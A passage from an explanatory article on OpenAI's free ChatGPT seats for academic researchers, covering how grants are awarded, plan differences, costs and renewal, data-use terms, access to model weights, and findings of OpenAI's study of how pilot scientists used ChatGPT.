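2. If OpenAI approves her, she signs in to ChatGPT with her institutional address and opens the link in the approval email.
3. She goes through a checkout, as a paying customer would, and sets up the workspace.
4. She selects the new workspace in ChatGPT and invites her collaborators from its settings.

Researchers promised a free account still go through a checkout, which may surprise them. OpenAI advises them to check that the promotion and the amount due match their offer before they confirm payment. One reason to check is that a researcher with a personal ChatGPT subscription could easily open the link while signed in to the wrong account. If the checkout shows a charge that the offer didn't mention, the researcher should ask OpenAI about it before paying.

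It also makes sense to choose collaborators before the approval email arrives, because all the seats in a grant expire on the same date. A student who joins in March gets less free access than one who joined in December.

Some researchers get their place through their university instead. Once OpenAI has approved an applicant for this route, the university's IT administrator tells her what to do next. She doesn't have to administer a workspace herself, but she may have to wait for her university to act after OpenAI has approved her. OpenAI refers people with delays to their workspace administrator first, and gives an email address for those who can't find out who that is.

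The program opens to researchers in India on 30 November, a week after the main opening date. The delay makes no difference to them as long as grants remain. But if Indian applicants draw on the same 50,000 grants as everyone else, other applicants have a week's head start.

### How far 50,000 grants will go

The November round is much larger than the first draw. If every recipient fills all three seats, the round would add 150,000 people to the 20,000 who had already joined. The total of 170,000 would still be 30,000 below OpenAI's ceiling.

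Even if OpenAI awards every grant, the program will almost certainly take in fewer than 200,000 researchers, because not every recipient will fill their seats. The round will take in 100,000 researchers if recipients invite an average of one person each, and 50,000 if nobody invites anyone. In the pilot, every invited collaborator used up a seat that another applicant might have won. OpenAI now counts grants instead, so inviting colleagues doesn't reduce anyone else's chance of getting one.

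On 27 November, four days into the round, OpenAI's help page gave no indication that the grants had run out. The page also has no running total, so researchers considering applying in December can't see how many are left.

At the pace of the summer pilot's first 12 days, OpenAI would receive 50,000 applications in about 46 days, and the grants would last until roughly 8 January. If 10,000 people from the waitlist received grants first, the rest would last until about the end of December. Rejected applications would make the supply last longer because they don't use up grants. But grants could also run out sooner, because the program is better known than it was in July and more people can meet the new publication rule. An eligible researcher who applies in early December probably has a good chance, but waiting for the spring term would be risky.

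### Is a queue fairer than a lottery?

OpenAI replaced the lottery after feedback from researchers, according to EconoTimes. The article doesn't specify their complaints, but they may have found it hard to plan around a lottery. An applicant doesn't know whether to pay for a subscription in the meantime, or whether to design a student's project around tools the group may never get. If she loses, she can't do anything to improve her chances next time. In a queue, an eligible researcher who applies early can be fairly confident of a place.

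The argument for a lottery is that applying first is a poor measure of who should get a place. A researcher may be slow to apply because she is teaching, doing fieldwork or looking after a child, or because nobody told her about the program. A draw gives her the same chance as a colleague who applied within the hour, as long as both meet the deadline. The applicants who are not selected also form a comparison group for studying the program's effects, whereas the 1,819 scientists in OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* had all enrolled.

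The pilot's lottery favored researchers who heard about the program early, such as those who followed technology news, much as a queue would. OpenAI announced no closing date for the first wave when it opened applications, and people had to hear about the program within 12 days, in the middle of summer, to apply before 10 August. The University of Oklahoma didn't write to its researchers until 27 August, so anyone there who first learned of the program from that letter could only join the waitlist.

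The same letter became an advantage in November, because those who had joined the waitlist after reading it, and who qualified, were due an email before the new round opened. Researchers at universities that never circulated the offer had to notice the announcement themselves during the week before 23 November, or apply after others had started. The main objection to a queue is that it favours well-informed researchers, who tend to work at universities with active research offices and colleagues who pass on this kind of news.

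The order of applications matters only if there are too few grants for every eligible person who wants one. The November round may have enough, since it has almost four times as many grants as the pilot had applications in its first 12 days. The lottery dealt with a severe shortage, and it was probably the better method for that, because a queue in July would have favored whoever happened to be online on launch day.

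If places become scarce again, OpenAI could combine the two methods by announcing a closing date, accepting applications for a month and then drawing lots among the eligible applicants. Researchers would know when to expect an answer, and nobody would lose a place by hearing the news a week late. OpenAI's November announcement already includes a world map of waitlist sign-ups by the estimated country of the applicant's institution. A second map, of grants awarded, would help show whether some countries are receiving few grants relative to their sign-ups.

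## What a free place includes and what happens when it ends

A seat in the pilot gave a researcher more than the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI promised access to ChatGPT Work, Codex and its frontier models, along with higher usage limits, more deep research and larger context windows. A larger context window lets a model take more text into account at once, so a researcher can ask about several long papers together.

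The strongest model at launch, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, solved 31.5% of the tasks in GeneBench Pro, a test of complex biological data analysis. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, but the two tests aren't comparable. A geneticist in the pilot had to expect failures on hard problems, even with the strongest model.

Participants could also use more than 75 life-science "skills" for tasks such as analysing sequencing data or modelling proteins. Connectors gave ChatGPT access to scientific literature, genomic and clinical databases, satellite imagery, computational notebooks and reference managers such as Zotero. OpenAI also offered training for beginners and advanced users, and specialists who could help researchers use the tools in their projects.

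Pilot participants keep Pro for the rest of their free year, but OpenAI can change what Pro includes. In September, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier* a cut to the $200 version of Pro, which is the closest to a pilot seat. A month later OpenAI cancelled the cut. It is unclear whether the cut would have affected pilot seats.

### What Plus includes now

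On the program's help page, OpenAI refers new participants to the ordinary Plus plan for general guidance, but warns that models and features can differ in the researcher workspace and that each award has its own usage limits.

Plus and Pro differ most in how long the models can think before they answer. At the end of October, Plus subscribers could use Medium and High thinking in ordinary chats, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Pro subscribers also had Extra High and the Pro models, which are for difficult tasks and longer work. The table compares the ordinary plans, using that guide and OpenAI's release notes.

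| | ChatGPT Plus | ChatGPT Pro, $200 version |
|---|---|---|
| Highest thinking level in ordinary chats | High | Extra High, plus the Pro models |
| GPT-6 Pro | No | Yes, with a weekly limit |
| GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT Work and Codex | Yes | Yes |
| Space, for sharing pages and files with a team | No | Yes |
| Dots, agents that keep working between conversations | No | Yes, but not in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area at launch |

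A mathematician on Plus who wants help with a hard proof should probably start in ChatGPT Work or Codex, where she can use Astra, because Plus does not include Pro models in ordinary chats. One of OpenAI's launch examples, the proof about geometry in many dimensions, came from researchers using GPT-5.5 Pro.

Since that guide, OpenAI has added GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT Work and Codex, on 17 November. Sol reached ordinary chats on 23 November, the day the new round opened. Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that the chat version is better at understanding images, following instructions and researching on the web. With so many new models since July, a Plus seat today may well be better at some tasks than a Pro seat was at launch.

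Soon after new participants started, their allowances began to run out faster. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error*, reported that OpenAI had been undercounting use of Astra and Sol since their release. After the correction, users would reach their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol. If the same task now uses 40% more of the allowance on Astra and 25% more on Sol, a researcher can do about 29% less work with Astra and 20% less with Sol before reaching the limit. OpenAI gave every paid account a one-time reset to make up for the change.

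A research group can't easily plan around these limits because OpenAI doesn't publish a fixed number of messages on its Plus page and notes there that limits can vary with demand. A group that needs to process 2,000 abstracts by a deadline could first run a small batch to see how much of the allowance it uses.

### Why OpenAI moved new participants to Plus

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it made the change because most pilot participants' usage would have fitted within Plus limits, and because the cheaper plan would let it give more research teams access.

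The first reason is believable. In its study of the pilot, OpenAI analysed just over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists, an average of about 275 each. That doesn't look like very heavy use for a pilot that began at the end of July, but the average may include a few people who use the tools all day, and a single Codex request can take far more computing than a chat question.

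"Most" also leaves out the heaviest users, for whom Pro was most valuable. EconoTimes gives no percentage, so the excluded group could be almost half of participants or only a few. That group probably includes people who run long analyses in Codex, who are also likely to be attempting the ambitious projects OpenAI highlighted at launch. Some researchers may stay within the limits for most of the year but exceed them in the two weeks before a conference deadline.

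The amount of use also doesn't fully measure what a researcher would lose. Someone who asks a Pro model one difficult question a week uses little of her allowance, but on Plus she couldn't select that model in an ordinary chat. It is unclear how OpenAI counted such people when it compared the pilot with the limits of Plus.

The two reasons also partly conflict. A participant who already stays within Plus limits will use about as much computing on Plus as on Pro, unless she relied on the more expensive Pro models. Moving her to Plus therefore saves OpenAI little, so most of the savings have to come from limiting heavy users and use of the Pro models. This is still a defensible choice, because the computing one person uses on enormous jobs could serve many colleagues who have no paid access, but it means some researchers will get less so that more people can take part.

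OpenAI could reduce that loss by offering a few larger allowances to people who can show they need them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, charges for larger allowances. Its *Expanding our support for scientists* (August 2026) announced free standard seats for scientists and premium seats with five times the usage limits for $15 a month.

Heavy users in OpenAI's program have fewer clear options. Eligible subscribers on OpenAI's ordinary plans can buy credits for more use of Codex and ChatGPT Work, but OpenAI doesn't say on the program's help page whether participants can too. Participants could pay for a separate Pro account, and those in US life-science laboratories may be able to get Business seats through the Rosalind Academic Plan.

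### What a team's seats would cost

At list price, a pilot seat was worth ten times as much as a seat in the November round. The pilot's ChatGPT Pro seats, at $200 a month, come to $2,400 a year each, or $12,000 for a team of five. The November round's Plus seats, at $20 a month, come to $240 a year each, or $720 for a team of three. The list price of one full pilot team would cover a year of Plus for 50 people.

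The cost to OpenAI depends mainly on how much computing participants use. Someone who opens ChatGPT twice a month costs the company very little on either plan, while someone who keeps several Codex tasks running all day could cost more than the list price.

The seats can also be worth less to a university than their list price. The University of Iowa (2025) set the price of a ChatGPT Edu licence at $156 a year, about a third less than a year of Plus, so three people there could have had Edu for $468 a year. Few laboratories would have spent $12,000 on Pro accounts without the program, so a full pilot grant probably saved most of them much less than that.

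### Free seats at universities with ChatGPT Edu

If a researcher receives her free seat through her university, the free period begins on the date in the university's order form. If she sets up her own workspace, it begins when OpenAI activates her account. OpenAI promises "up to" 12 months, so she should check her award for the exact end date.

The value of a free seat depends on what the university already provides. At Stanford University, the standard level of ChatGPT Edu is free to all active faculty, students, postdoctoral researchers and staff, but the Pro level must be charged to a university account. A Pro seat in the pilot might have saved a Stanford postdoctoral researcher's laboratory a significant amount of money, but a Plus seat may add little to what she already has. A Plus seat could be more useful at Washington University in St. Louis, which subsidises only some accounts.

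A university account can also outlast the free year as long as the university keeps paying, which isn't certain everywhere. For example, University of Utah leaders are studying how people use ChatGPT Edu to design a long-term service at a reasonable cost, and they hope to keep as many of ChatGPT Edu's features as possible.

Moving earlier work into a university's workspace is easier from some accounts than from others. The University of Washington lets people who have a personal workspace under their university address keep it separate or merge it into the Edu workspace. The University of Tartu in Estonia explains in *ChatGPT Education* that conversations from a Plus or Pro account move across, and that ChatGPT cancels and refunds the old subscription. Tartu doesn't offer a transfer from a Business account.

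The free researcher workspace combines features of both kinds of account, with Plus seats but one person who sets it up and invites the others. OpenAI doesn't explain on the help page whether participants can merge it into an Edu workspace. Anyone who wants to should ask the university's IT department well before the grant ends.

### What happens after 12 months

OpenAI's help page for the program clearly states when free access ends but leaves out most of what happens next. It doesn't cover whether a grant renews, whether OpenAI will charge anyone after the free period, or whether participants will get a warning. It also doesn't explain how to export conversations and files, or how long they remain available. The award email or the checkout page may answer some of these questions, so copies of both are worth keeping.

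Under the general rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plus promotions and referrals*, a subscription renews at the standard price when a promotion ends, unless the subscriber cancels at least 24 hours before. If a full research grant renewed this way at the ordinary Plus price, the team would owe $60 a month. But OpenAI wrote those rules mainly for promotional codes from partner companies and doesn't say they cover the academic program. OpenAI says some promotions for its cheaper ChatGPT Go plan renew automatically and others don't.

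When OpenAI gave users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go in November 2025, they had to add a payment method at checkout, according to The Week's *ChatGPT Go 1-year free trial for Indian users comes with THIS catch* (2025). OpenAI doesn't say on its help page whether researchers must also add one.

A researcher who cancels in the first week to avoid a later charge might lose almost the whole free year. Under the general Plus rules, free access may end as soon as the subscriber cancels, and she can't reuse the code. OpenAI hasn't clarified which rules apply to this program, so until it does, it is safer to ask support before cancelling and to set a reminder for a month before the end date.

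Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) shows how a company can settle most of these questions in advance.

| | ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | OpenAI's general Plus promotions | Claude Team plan for scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal after the offer | Not stated | Automatic, at the standard price | Automatic, at the price then current |
| Warning before renewal | Not stated | Not stated | Email to the account's administrator |
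| Access after cancelling early | Not stated | May end immediately if the offer is free | Continues until the next billing period |
| Inactive accounts | Not stated | Not stated | May lose the offer after 90 days without use |
| Exporting work at the end | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's terms are clearer but not especially generous. Applicants must give a payment method, and a laboratory that ignores the email will start paying. But the laboratory's head can read the terms in August and budget the right amount for next year.

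### How hard it would be to leave

Srugim's worry about dependence applies more to some uses of ChatGPT than to others. Much of the use in the pilot would be easy to move to another chatbot, because reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A biologist, for example, can ask another chatbot to summarise papers and tidy her paragraphs.

A researcher leaving ChatGPT would have established alternatives, because scientists already use rival products for similar work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and found that scientists use it for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. Both companies studied their own products, and neither figure shows how often scientists switch tools.

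A group's established workflows would take longer to move. Code that Codex has written is easy to move if the group keeps it in its own files. Saved instructions are also easy to copy, though they may need adjusting for a different model. The group may have to rebuild scheduled tasks, custom assistants and database connections from scratch, which requires someone in the group to remember how they worked.

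Checking the new results could take even longer. One of OpenAI's examples in November was Arthur Porto's team at the Florida Museum of Natural History, which uses AI tools to turn photographs of specimens into searchable databases. Suppose a similar team has processed half its collection with one model and checked the results by hand. If it then changes models, it has to check a new sample, because the second model may make different errors. Without that check, the team might mistake a difference between the models for a difference between two groups of butterflies.

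Some of the dependence is on AI in general and would remain if a researcher switched suppliers. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half used some form of AI every day. Scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week. A postdoctoral researcher who has planned her projects around that time will miss it if her seat ends and she can't afford a replacement.

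For many groups, paying for Plus will be the cheapest option. At $20 a month, it would be good value even if it saved a scientist only an hour or two. Dependence is therefore less serious in the November round than in the pilot. A pilot team of five that wants to keep Pro would have to pay $12,000 a year, although it could move to Plus for $1,200 if its members can work within the limits. The problem is worst for groups with no software budget, which are the ones OpenAI most wanted to reach. A laboratory that pays for its chemicals month by month may struggle to find even $720.

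Rival offers reduce the pressure to stay with OpenAI when a grant ends. Anthropic's plan gives an eligible laboratory 1 to 25 free seats for a year, and the University of Rhode Island has told its researchers about it. Only the head of a research group or equivalent can apply, so a postdoctoral researcher with an OpenAI grant would need her supervisor to do so. Anthropic has initially capped the offer at 10,000 scientists but intends to expand it. A group that moves to Anthropic when its OpenAI grant ends might get a second free year, but it would face the same decision when that year ends.

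Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are a more lasting alternative. A laboratory can keep using the same version for as long as it can run it, and no company can end that access when a promotion expires. But the laboratory needs suitable hardware and someone to maintain the system, and the model may be weaker than the best commercial ones. A university could spread the expense across many departments by running one model for all of them.

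While its free seats still work, a group can make leaving easier by saving its instructions as plain text files alongside its code, keeping its own copies of important conversations, and running a sample of its usual tasks on another model every few months. If the results are good enough, the group will know before the end date that it can manage without ChatGPT.

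## Who controls the data and the models

When OpenAI announced the program in July, it offered workspaces with "business-grade privacy and security protections" and said that "data is not used to train our models by default". In November, it repeated the promise about training. Axios's July report left out "by default", which made the promise sound absolute, although a default setting can be changed.

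OpenAI doesn't explain on the program's help page who can change this one, or how. Its rules for business customers give some indication, since they let OpenAI train on data that a customer has explicitly chosen to share, for example through some feedback tools. OpenAI also wants participants to report where its models fall short, and a chemist who flags a wrong answer about an unpublished compound might unintentionally share the whole conversation. It would be safer to reproduce the mistake with a published compound first.

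The default also applies only to accounts in the program. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people were reading ordinary ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those chats contained sensitive personal information. Many participants probably also have a personal ChatGPT account, and the default doesn't cover a draft paper they paste there by mistake.

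### Which terms apply

"Business-grade" has no fixed meaning, and OpenAI doesn't define it in the launch announcement. On the help page, OpenAI places participants' data under its Privacy Policy. Business customers have a separate contract. An older version of that contract, the *Business Terms*, covers organisations' plans and leaves individual plans to other terms. The academic program has features of both kinds of plan, since it now puts Plus seats, normally an individual plan, in a shared workspace. It is unclear whether a contract like the business one applies to the program, so the table is a comparison, not a list of participants' rights.

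| | The program's help page | OpenAI's older business terms |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' data | Not by default | No use of customers' content to develop or improve OpenAI's services |
| Studying users' data | Allowed, including in combination with public data | Only uses needed to provide the service, obey the law and enforce OpenAI's policies |
| Ownership of ChatGPT's output | Not stated | The customer owns it |
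| Deletion | Not stated | Within 30 days of the contract's end, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep the data |

Business customers had stronger protection under that older text, because OpenAI limited almost everything it could do with their content. Participants in the academic program have a promise about training, but OpenAI reserves the right to study what they do. So "business-grade" may describe the security of the workspace better than the limits on how OpenAI can use the data.

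A third document, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), could also matter because it takes priority over a user's other agreement with OpenAI wherever the two conflict. The company updated it three days before announcing the November round. A researcher who saves the terms she accepts at checkout should save this document too.

### Training on messages and studying them

OpenAI's promise about training doesn't prevent it from studying participants' messages. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the messages, and the model may later repeat some of what it learned to someone else. OpenAI could study the messages and learn about the people who wrote them without changing the model.

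According to the help page, OpenAI may use application data and anything participants share through their accounts to study how people use ChatGPT, and may combine these with publicly available data. It could, for example, match a mathematician's account with her published papers. OpenAI promises to publish any findings only in aggregate, de-identified form.

OpenAI's economists have already studied the pilot this way, using more than 580,000 messages from ordinary chats, ChatGPT Work and Codex. According to 智东西, an automated tool sorted the messages by activity, such as reading literature, writing code or analysing data. The research team saw only the tool's labels, not the messages or ChatGPT's replies. For the paper's main comparisons, OpenAI divided the 1,819 scientists into seven fields, with an average of about 260 people in each, and three age groups. It would be hard to recognise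 a particular scientist in groups of that size.

This method protected participants' privacy. But 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, repeated a criticism reported in *Nature* that nobody could check by hand whether the tool had sorted the messages correctly, because the team didn't read them. OpenAI could have measured the tool's errors by asking a few hundred volunteers to let people read some of their messages.

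It is less clear what the pilot participants knew about the study. In the launch announcement, OpenAI invited their feedback but didn't mention a study of their messages. The current help page mentions the study, but it is unclear whether people who joined in the summer saw this wording before they accepted. The page doesn't describe a way to opt out of the research while staying in the program. Participants who object can keep sensitive work out of the workspace, but then they get less use from their free seats.

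### Could OpenAI learn what scientists are about to discover?

The labels in OpenAI's study reveal little about anyone's unpublished ideas, but a more detailed analysis could reveal much more. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarises an article in *Science* by Tom Howarth about this possibility. Howarth's article begins with two disputes.

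In one dispute, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether extensive work he and Levent Alpöge had done in Codex could have contributed. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that their recent activity in Codex could not have influenced the model or the result. The other dispute began when Anthropic announced a newly identified enzyme system. This worried Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, because his group had spent years on similar systems and had given Claude drafts of unpublished papers. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts.

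Neither scientist claimed to have proof, and similar ideas often occur to several groups at once. Anthropic's reply, as Research POP reports it, covers only training. OpenAI's denial is broader and covers any influence on the result, but outsiders have to trust the company's own investigation.

Howarth's article also describes the risk that a company could analyse many conversations together to see which problems are attracting attention, where researchers are stuck and which approaches seem close to working, even if no model memorises anyone's draft. Removing names gives less protection in a small field. If only a dozen people in the world work on a certain class of equations, and three of them suddenly start asking about the same technique, that pattern could be informative.

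OpenAI's promise on the help page limits the form in which it publishes its studies, but not which employees may see the results before publication or what else they may do with them. This matters more to mathematicians now than it did in July, because OpenAI has since become a very productive competitor in their field. There is no evidence that it has looked for research ideas in participants' accounts, and doing so would stretch the meaning of studying "how ChatGPT is used". OpenAI could largely settle the matter by promising that employees who choose its research problems can't access participants' messages or analyses of their topics.

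Until then, researchers have to decide which work is too sensitive to share. Most can probably ask for help with a plotting script without worrying. A group a month from announcing a result it has pursued for five years has more reason to be careful. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers, which Research POP suggests for especially sensitive material. Material that belongs to someone else or is covered by a collaboration agreement may not be suitable for any outside service.

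### Who owns the results and who can see the conversations

Under OpenAI's older business terms, customers keep their rights in whatever they type, and OpenAI transfers to them any rights it has in the output. OpenAI also warns in these terms that other users may receive similar output, so a researcher can own the text of an answer without an exclusive claim to the idea in it.

These terms settle ownership only between OpenAI and its customer, and a university may have its own claim to the work. UC Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services*, for example, let users keep their rights in what they enter and receive, but also preserve any rights the University of California already has. If collaborators come from different institutions, two or three universities might have a claim to code from the same workspace. Colleagues who expect to patent or sell something should agree on ownership before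 they start.

The customer is also responsible for checking the output. Except in cases such as gross negligence, the older terms cap OpenAI's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the same clause applied to a free seat, the cap would be zero.

A researcher who sets up her own workspace seems to be its administrator, while a university's IT staff have that role for people who join through the university. OpenAI doesn't explain on the help page what either kind of administrator can see.

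Evidence from other workspaces is mixed. The University of Colorado's *ChatGPT Edu - Data Transparency* says that the IT department cannot view individual conversations, except to meet legal obligations. The department can see usage data for a rolling 90 days, such as how many messages involved a particular tool. Somantix Ledger's blog post *OpenAI Gives Workspace Admins The Keys To Employee Chats* describes much wider powers under OpenAI's enterprise terms. According to the post, administrators can view, export and delete conversations and decide how long to keep them, and OpenAI has more room than before to hold data past 30 days.

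The two accounts may both be right, since they concern different plans and a university can choose not to use every power its contract gives it. But a doctoral student in her supervisor's workspace can't tell from either account whether the supervisor can read her chats. She should ask before she uses the workspace to draft a complaint or an application to another laboratory.

Some people at OpenAI may also be able to see conversations. Usercentrics, a company that sells privacy software, says that OpenAI may run business customers' data through automated safety tools, and that people review it only under certain conditions. A similar arrangement for participants would still be much more private than what Cox described for ordinary users.

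### Why some AI researchers want the weights

The terms described so far cover ChatGPT's inputs and outputs. Some scientists who study AI want the model itself and its training data, but the program provides neither. According to Axios, researchers have argued that limited access can hamper independent evaluation, reproducibility and safety work.

Training data matter for evaluation because they may include the test questions. If a model answers 90% of the questions on a chemistry exam correctly, an outsider can't easily tell how much of that score comes from reasoning and how much from memorizing an answer key posted online. OpenAI publishes some information about its data, and its list of policy pages includes a summary that California law requires, but a researcher can't use a summary to check whether the data included her exam questions.

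Weights matter for safety research because they let scientists look at what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Someone with only a ChatGPT account can see that a model gives a misleading answer, but with the weights she could also look for the internal activity that leads to it, change that activity and see whether the answer changes.

OpenAI and Anthropic reply that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse. This is a serious argument, because a person who holds the weights can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the company can't monitor that copy or take it back. One bad user could do more damage with a more capable model, and weights shared with up to 200,000 participants would be unlikely to stay secret.

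Contract terms can limit AI researchers further. Under OpenAI's older business terms, customers may not try to discover the underlying components of its models or use ChatGPT's output to develop competing ones. They may use the output to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute them. If these terms apply to her seat, a computer scientist who trained a small chatbot on ChatGPT's answers and published it could therefore break them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compares the terms of five AI companies, including OpenAI, and finds that restrictions on researchers vary substantially in how strict and specific they are, with particular complications for security research and computational social science.

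OpenAI has begun to offer some outsiders another kind of access. On the day it announced the November round, it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, about independent evaluations of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are taking part in the pilot, and the protocol provides for a secure environment on site. This is a sensible answer to the misuse problem because outsiders can examine a system without taking a copy away. But it does little for university researchers outside those four groups, and other scientists can't easily repeat an experiment done inside OpenAI.

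### When a missing model matters

For most participants, not having the models' weights will make little difference. A chemist might ask Codex for a script that estimates reaction rates from her measurements. She can then read the script, test it on a reaction whose rate she already knows and publish it with her paper, all without the model. Other chemists can run it on their own computers years later, even if OpenAI has withdrawn every model it offers today.

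A computer scientist who studies the models themselves is in a worse position. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol answers 500 factual questions correctly, she objects to every answer, and the model retracts 150 of them (30%). A reviewer asks her to repeat the experiment with more polite objections. By then OpenAI has withdrawn the model, and its successor retracts only 12% of its answers. She can't tell whether the drop comes from the politer wording or the change of model. She still has the old transcripts, but she can't run new tests on the old model, and nobody else can rerun the original experiment to check her 30% figure.

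This could easily happen within one free year. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in less than four months, and peer review often takes longer. If the computer scientist had the weights, suitable hardware and a record of her settings, she could rerun the same version at any time.

OpenAI could solve part of her problem without giving anyone the weights by keeping withdrawn models available to researchers on its own servers for a few years, under fixed version names. She still couldn't look inside the model, but she could finish her experiment and others could repeat it. The misuse argument is much weaker against this proposal, because OpenAI would keep the weights and could still monitor use. The main obstacle would probably be the cost of running old models for a few people.

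### How far the terms answer the worry about "control of knowledge"

Levy's phrase in the Srugim article covers several fears. OpenAI's terms best address the most concrete one, that a scientist's unpublished idea will enter a model and appear in a rival's chat. By default, that shouldn't happen to participants who use the right account and are careful with feedback. Ownership of results also looks like a minor concern, although OpenAI should state on the help page that participants own their output.

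The terms place weaker limits on what OpenAI may learn from patterns across many accounts. Its promise about publication protects participants from public embarrassment, but a mathematician may worry more about what the company itself knows.

A privacy policy can't limit OpenAI's power over the models, because that power doesn't depend on anyone's data. Even if OpenAI promised never to store messages, it could still withdraw a model in the middle of an experiment or change which topics the model refuses to discuss. Participating researchers would need a separate commitment, such as six months' notice before OpenAI withdraws a model.

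## What the pilot shows about the benefit to research

The most detailed evidence on whether free seats help research comes from OpenAI's study of the pilot. Chris Liao, Carl Shan and Aaron Chatterji finished *Science at the Frontier* on 6 November 2026, and OpenAI released it ten days later, when it announced the new round. Shan works at OpenAI, Chatterji is at both OpenAI and Duke University, and Liao, from the University of California, Berkeley, is a paid OpenAI contractor. Outsiders could hardly have done the study, since only OpenAI holds the messages. But the company was reporting on its own product while expanding the program, and its web page about the study used two of the most flattering figures as headings.

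The study uses more than 580,000 research messages from 1,819 participants, which an automated tool sorted by activity, and a survey answered by 251 of them, about one in seven. Figures for what scientists did with ChatGPT come from the messages, while figures for what they gained are the respondents' own estimates. The 1,819 participants are fewer than a tenth of the 20,000 researchers who had joined by mid-November, so they probably joined early.

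### What scientists asked ChatGPT to do

Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication another 27%, according to 智东西. This average gives every participant equal weight, so a few heavy users can't distort it. Suppose a physicist sends 900 messages, all about code, and a biologist sends 100, all about writing. Writing makes up 10% of their combined messages, but an average of 50% across the two scientists.

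The share of messages is a poor measure of how much work ChatGPT does. A request to tidy an abstract and a request for Codex to spend an hour on a dataset can each take one message, so coding and analysis may account for much more of the benefit than of the messages. They may also have the most room to grow. Zhicheng Lin, who studies how science works at Yonsei University in South Korea, said that scientists still make fairly limited use of AI, especially with data and software. His remark appears in *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026), a report by the Emirati newspaper البيان on the study and on *Nature*'s coverage of it.

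One of OpenAI's headings gives 68% as the proportion of scientists who used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Scientists were counted if they sent at least three such messages during the study, which they could do in a single conversation. The figure therefore measures how many scientists tried ChatGPT for ideas, but not how much their research depends on it.

In about 35% of the messages about ideas, the scientist supplied a specific problem and asked for help with it. In another 36%, she asked ChatGPT to improve an idea she already had. She asked it to propose research questions in only 23%, and the remaining 6% didn't fit any of these groups. Liao and his co-authors found that scientists often asked for proposals while they were looking for a direction. Once they were working on a particular question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

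Scientists also asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of requests. The rate was 38% for writing and communication, and 34% both for research software and for analyzing evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

OpenAI presents this as evidence that scientists stay involved after they delegate a task. It probably is, but a follow-up can also mean that the first answer was bad. A scientist who doesn't follow up may have been satisfied, may have missed a mistake, or may have checked the answer elsewhere by running the code or opening the cited paper, which the messages would not show.

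### How much time participants think they saved

Overall, survey participants estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would have taken about 1.9 times as long without AI. The table converts the main estimates into time saved. If a task takes *r* times as long without AI, using AI saves 1 − 1/*r* of the time it would otherwise take.

| Activity | Time without AI, compared with time using it | Time saved |
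|---|---|---|
| Research software and code | 2.83 times | 65% |
| Developing ideas | About 2 times | About 50% |
| All activities together | About 1.9 times | About 47% |
| Research administration | 1.35 times | 26% |

Administration had the lowest ratio of the eight activities in the survey.

The overall figure covers only AI-assisted tasks. Much of a project may not involve AI, so participants may not finish projects in half the time. If AI-assisted tasks used to take up a share *p* of a project, and AI makes them *r* times as fast, the project now takes 1 − *p* + *p*/*r* of its former time. With *r* at 1.9, a biologist who spends 60% of a project growing cells and running experiments, and uses AI for the other 40%, would finish in 81% of the former time, a saving of 19%. A mathematician who can use AI for 80% of her work would save 38%.

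The study's introduction raises the same problem, that gains in some tasks may do little for science overall if other essential tasks remain slow. There are signs that this is already happening. In the Google survey, Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists put most of the time they saved back into research, but the scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking AI output. If a laboratory's postdoctoral researchers produce twice as many ideas but still share the same two microscopes, the result will mainly be a longer wait to use them.

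### What participants expect from AI

OpenAI's other headline figure, that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, comes from 250 answers. It measures expectations about AI in general, so it isn't evidence that the program achieved anything. OpenAI also grouped the 367 reasons people gave in 224 written answers. Of these, 52% were about finishing research tasks faster, 23% about finding more promising questions and 14% about exploring a wider range of questions.

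OpenAI asked respondents to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. About 22% thought AI would cut this to three years or less, and 50% thought it would take four to seven years. البيان opened its article with the expectation that AI could bring discoveries forward by up to six years, which comes from subtracting the four years in the second range from ten. That figure applies to an imaginary discovery, and it isn't an upper limit, since the 22% expected to save at least seven years.

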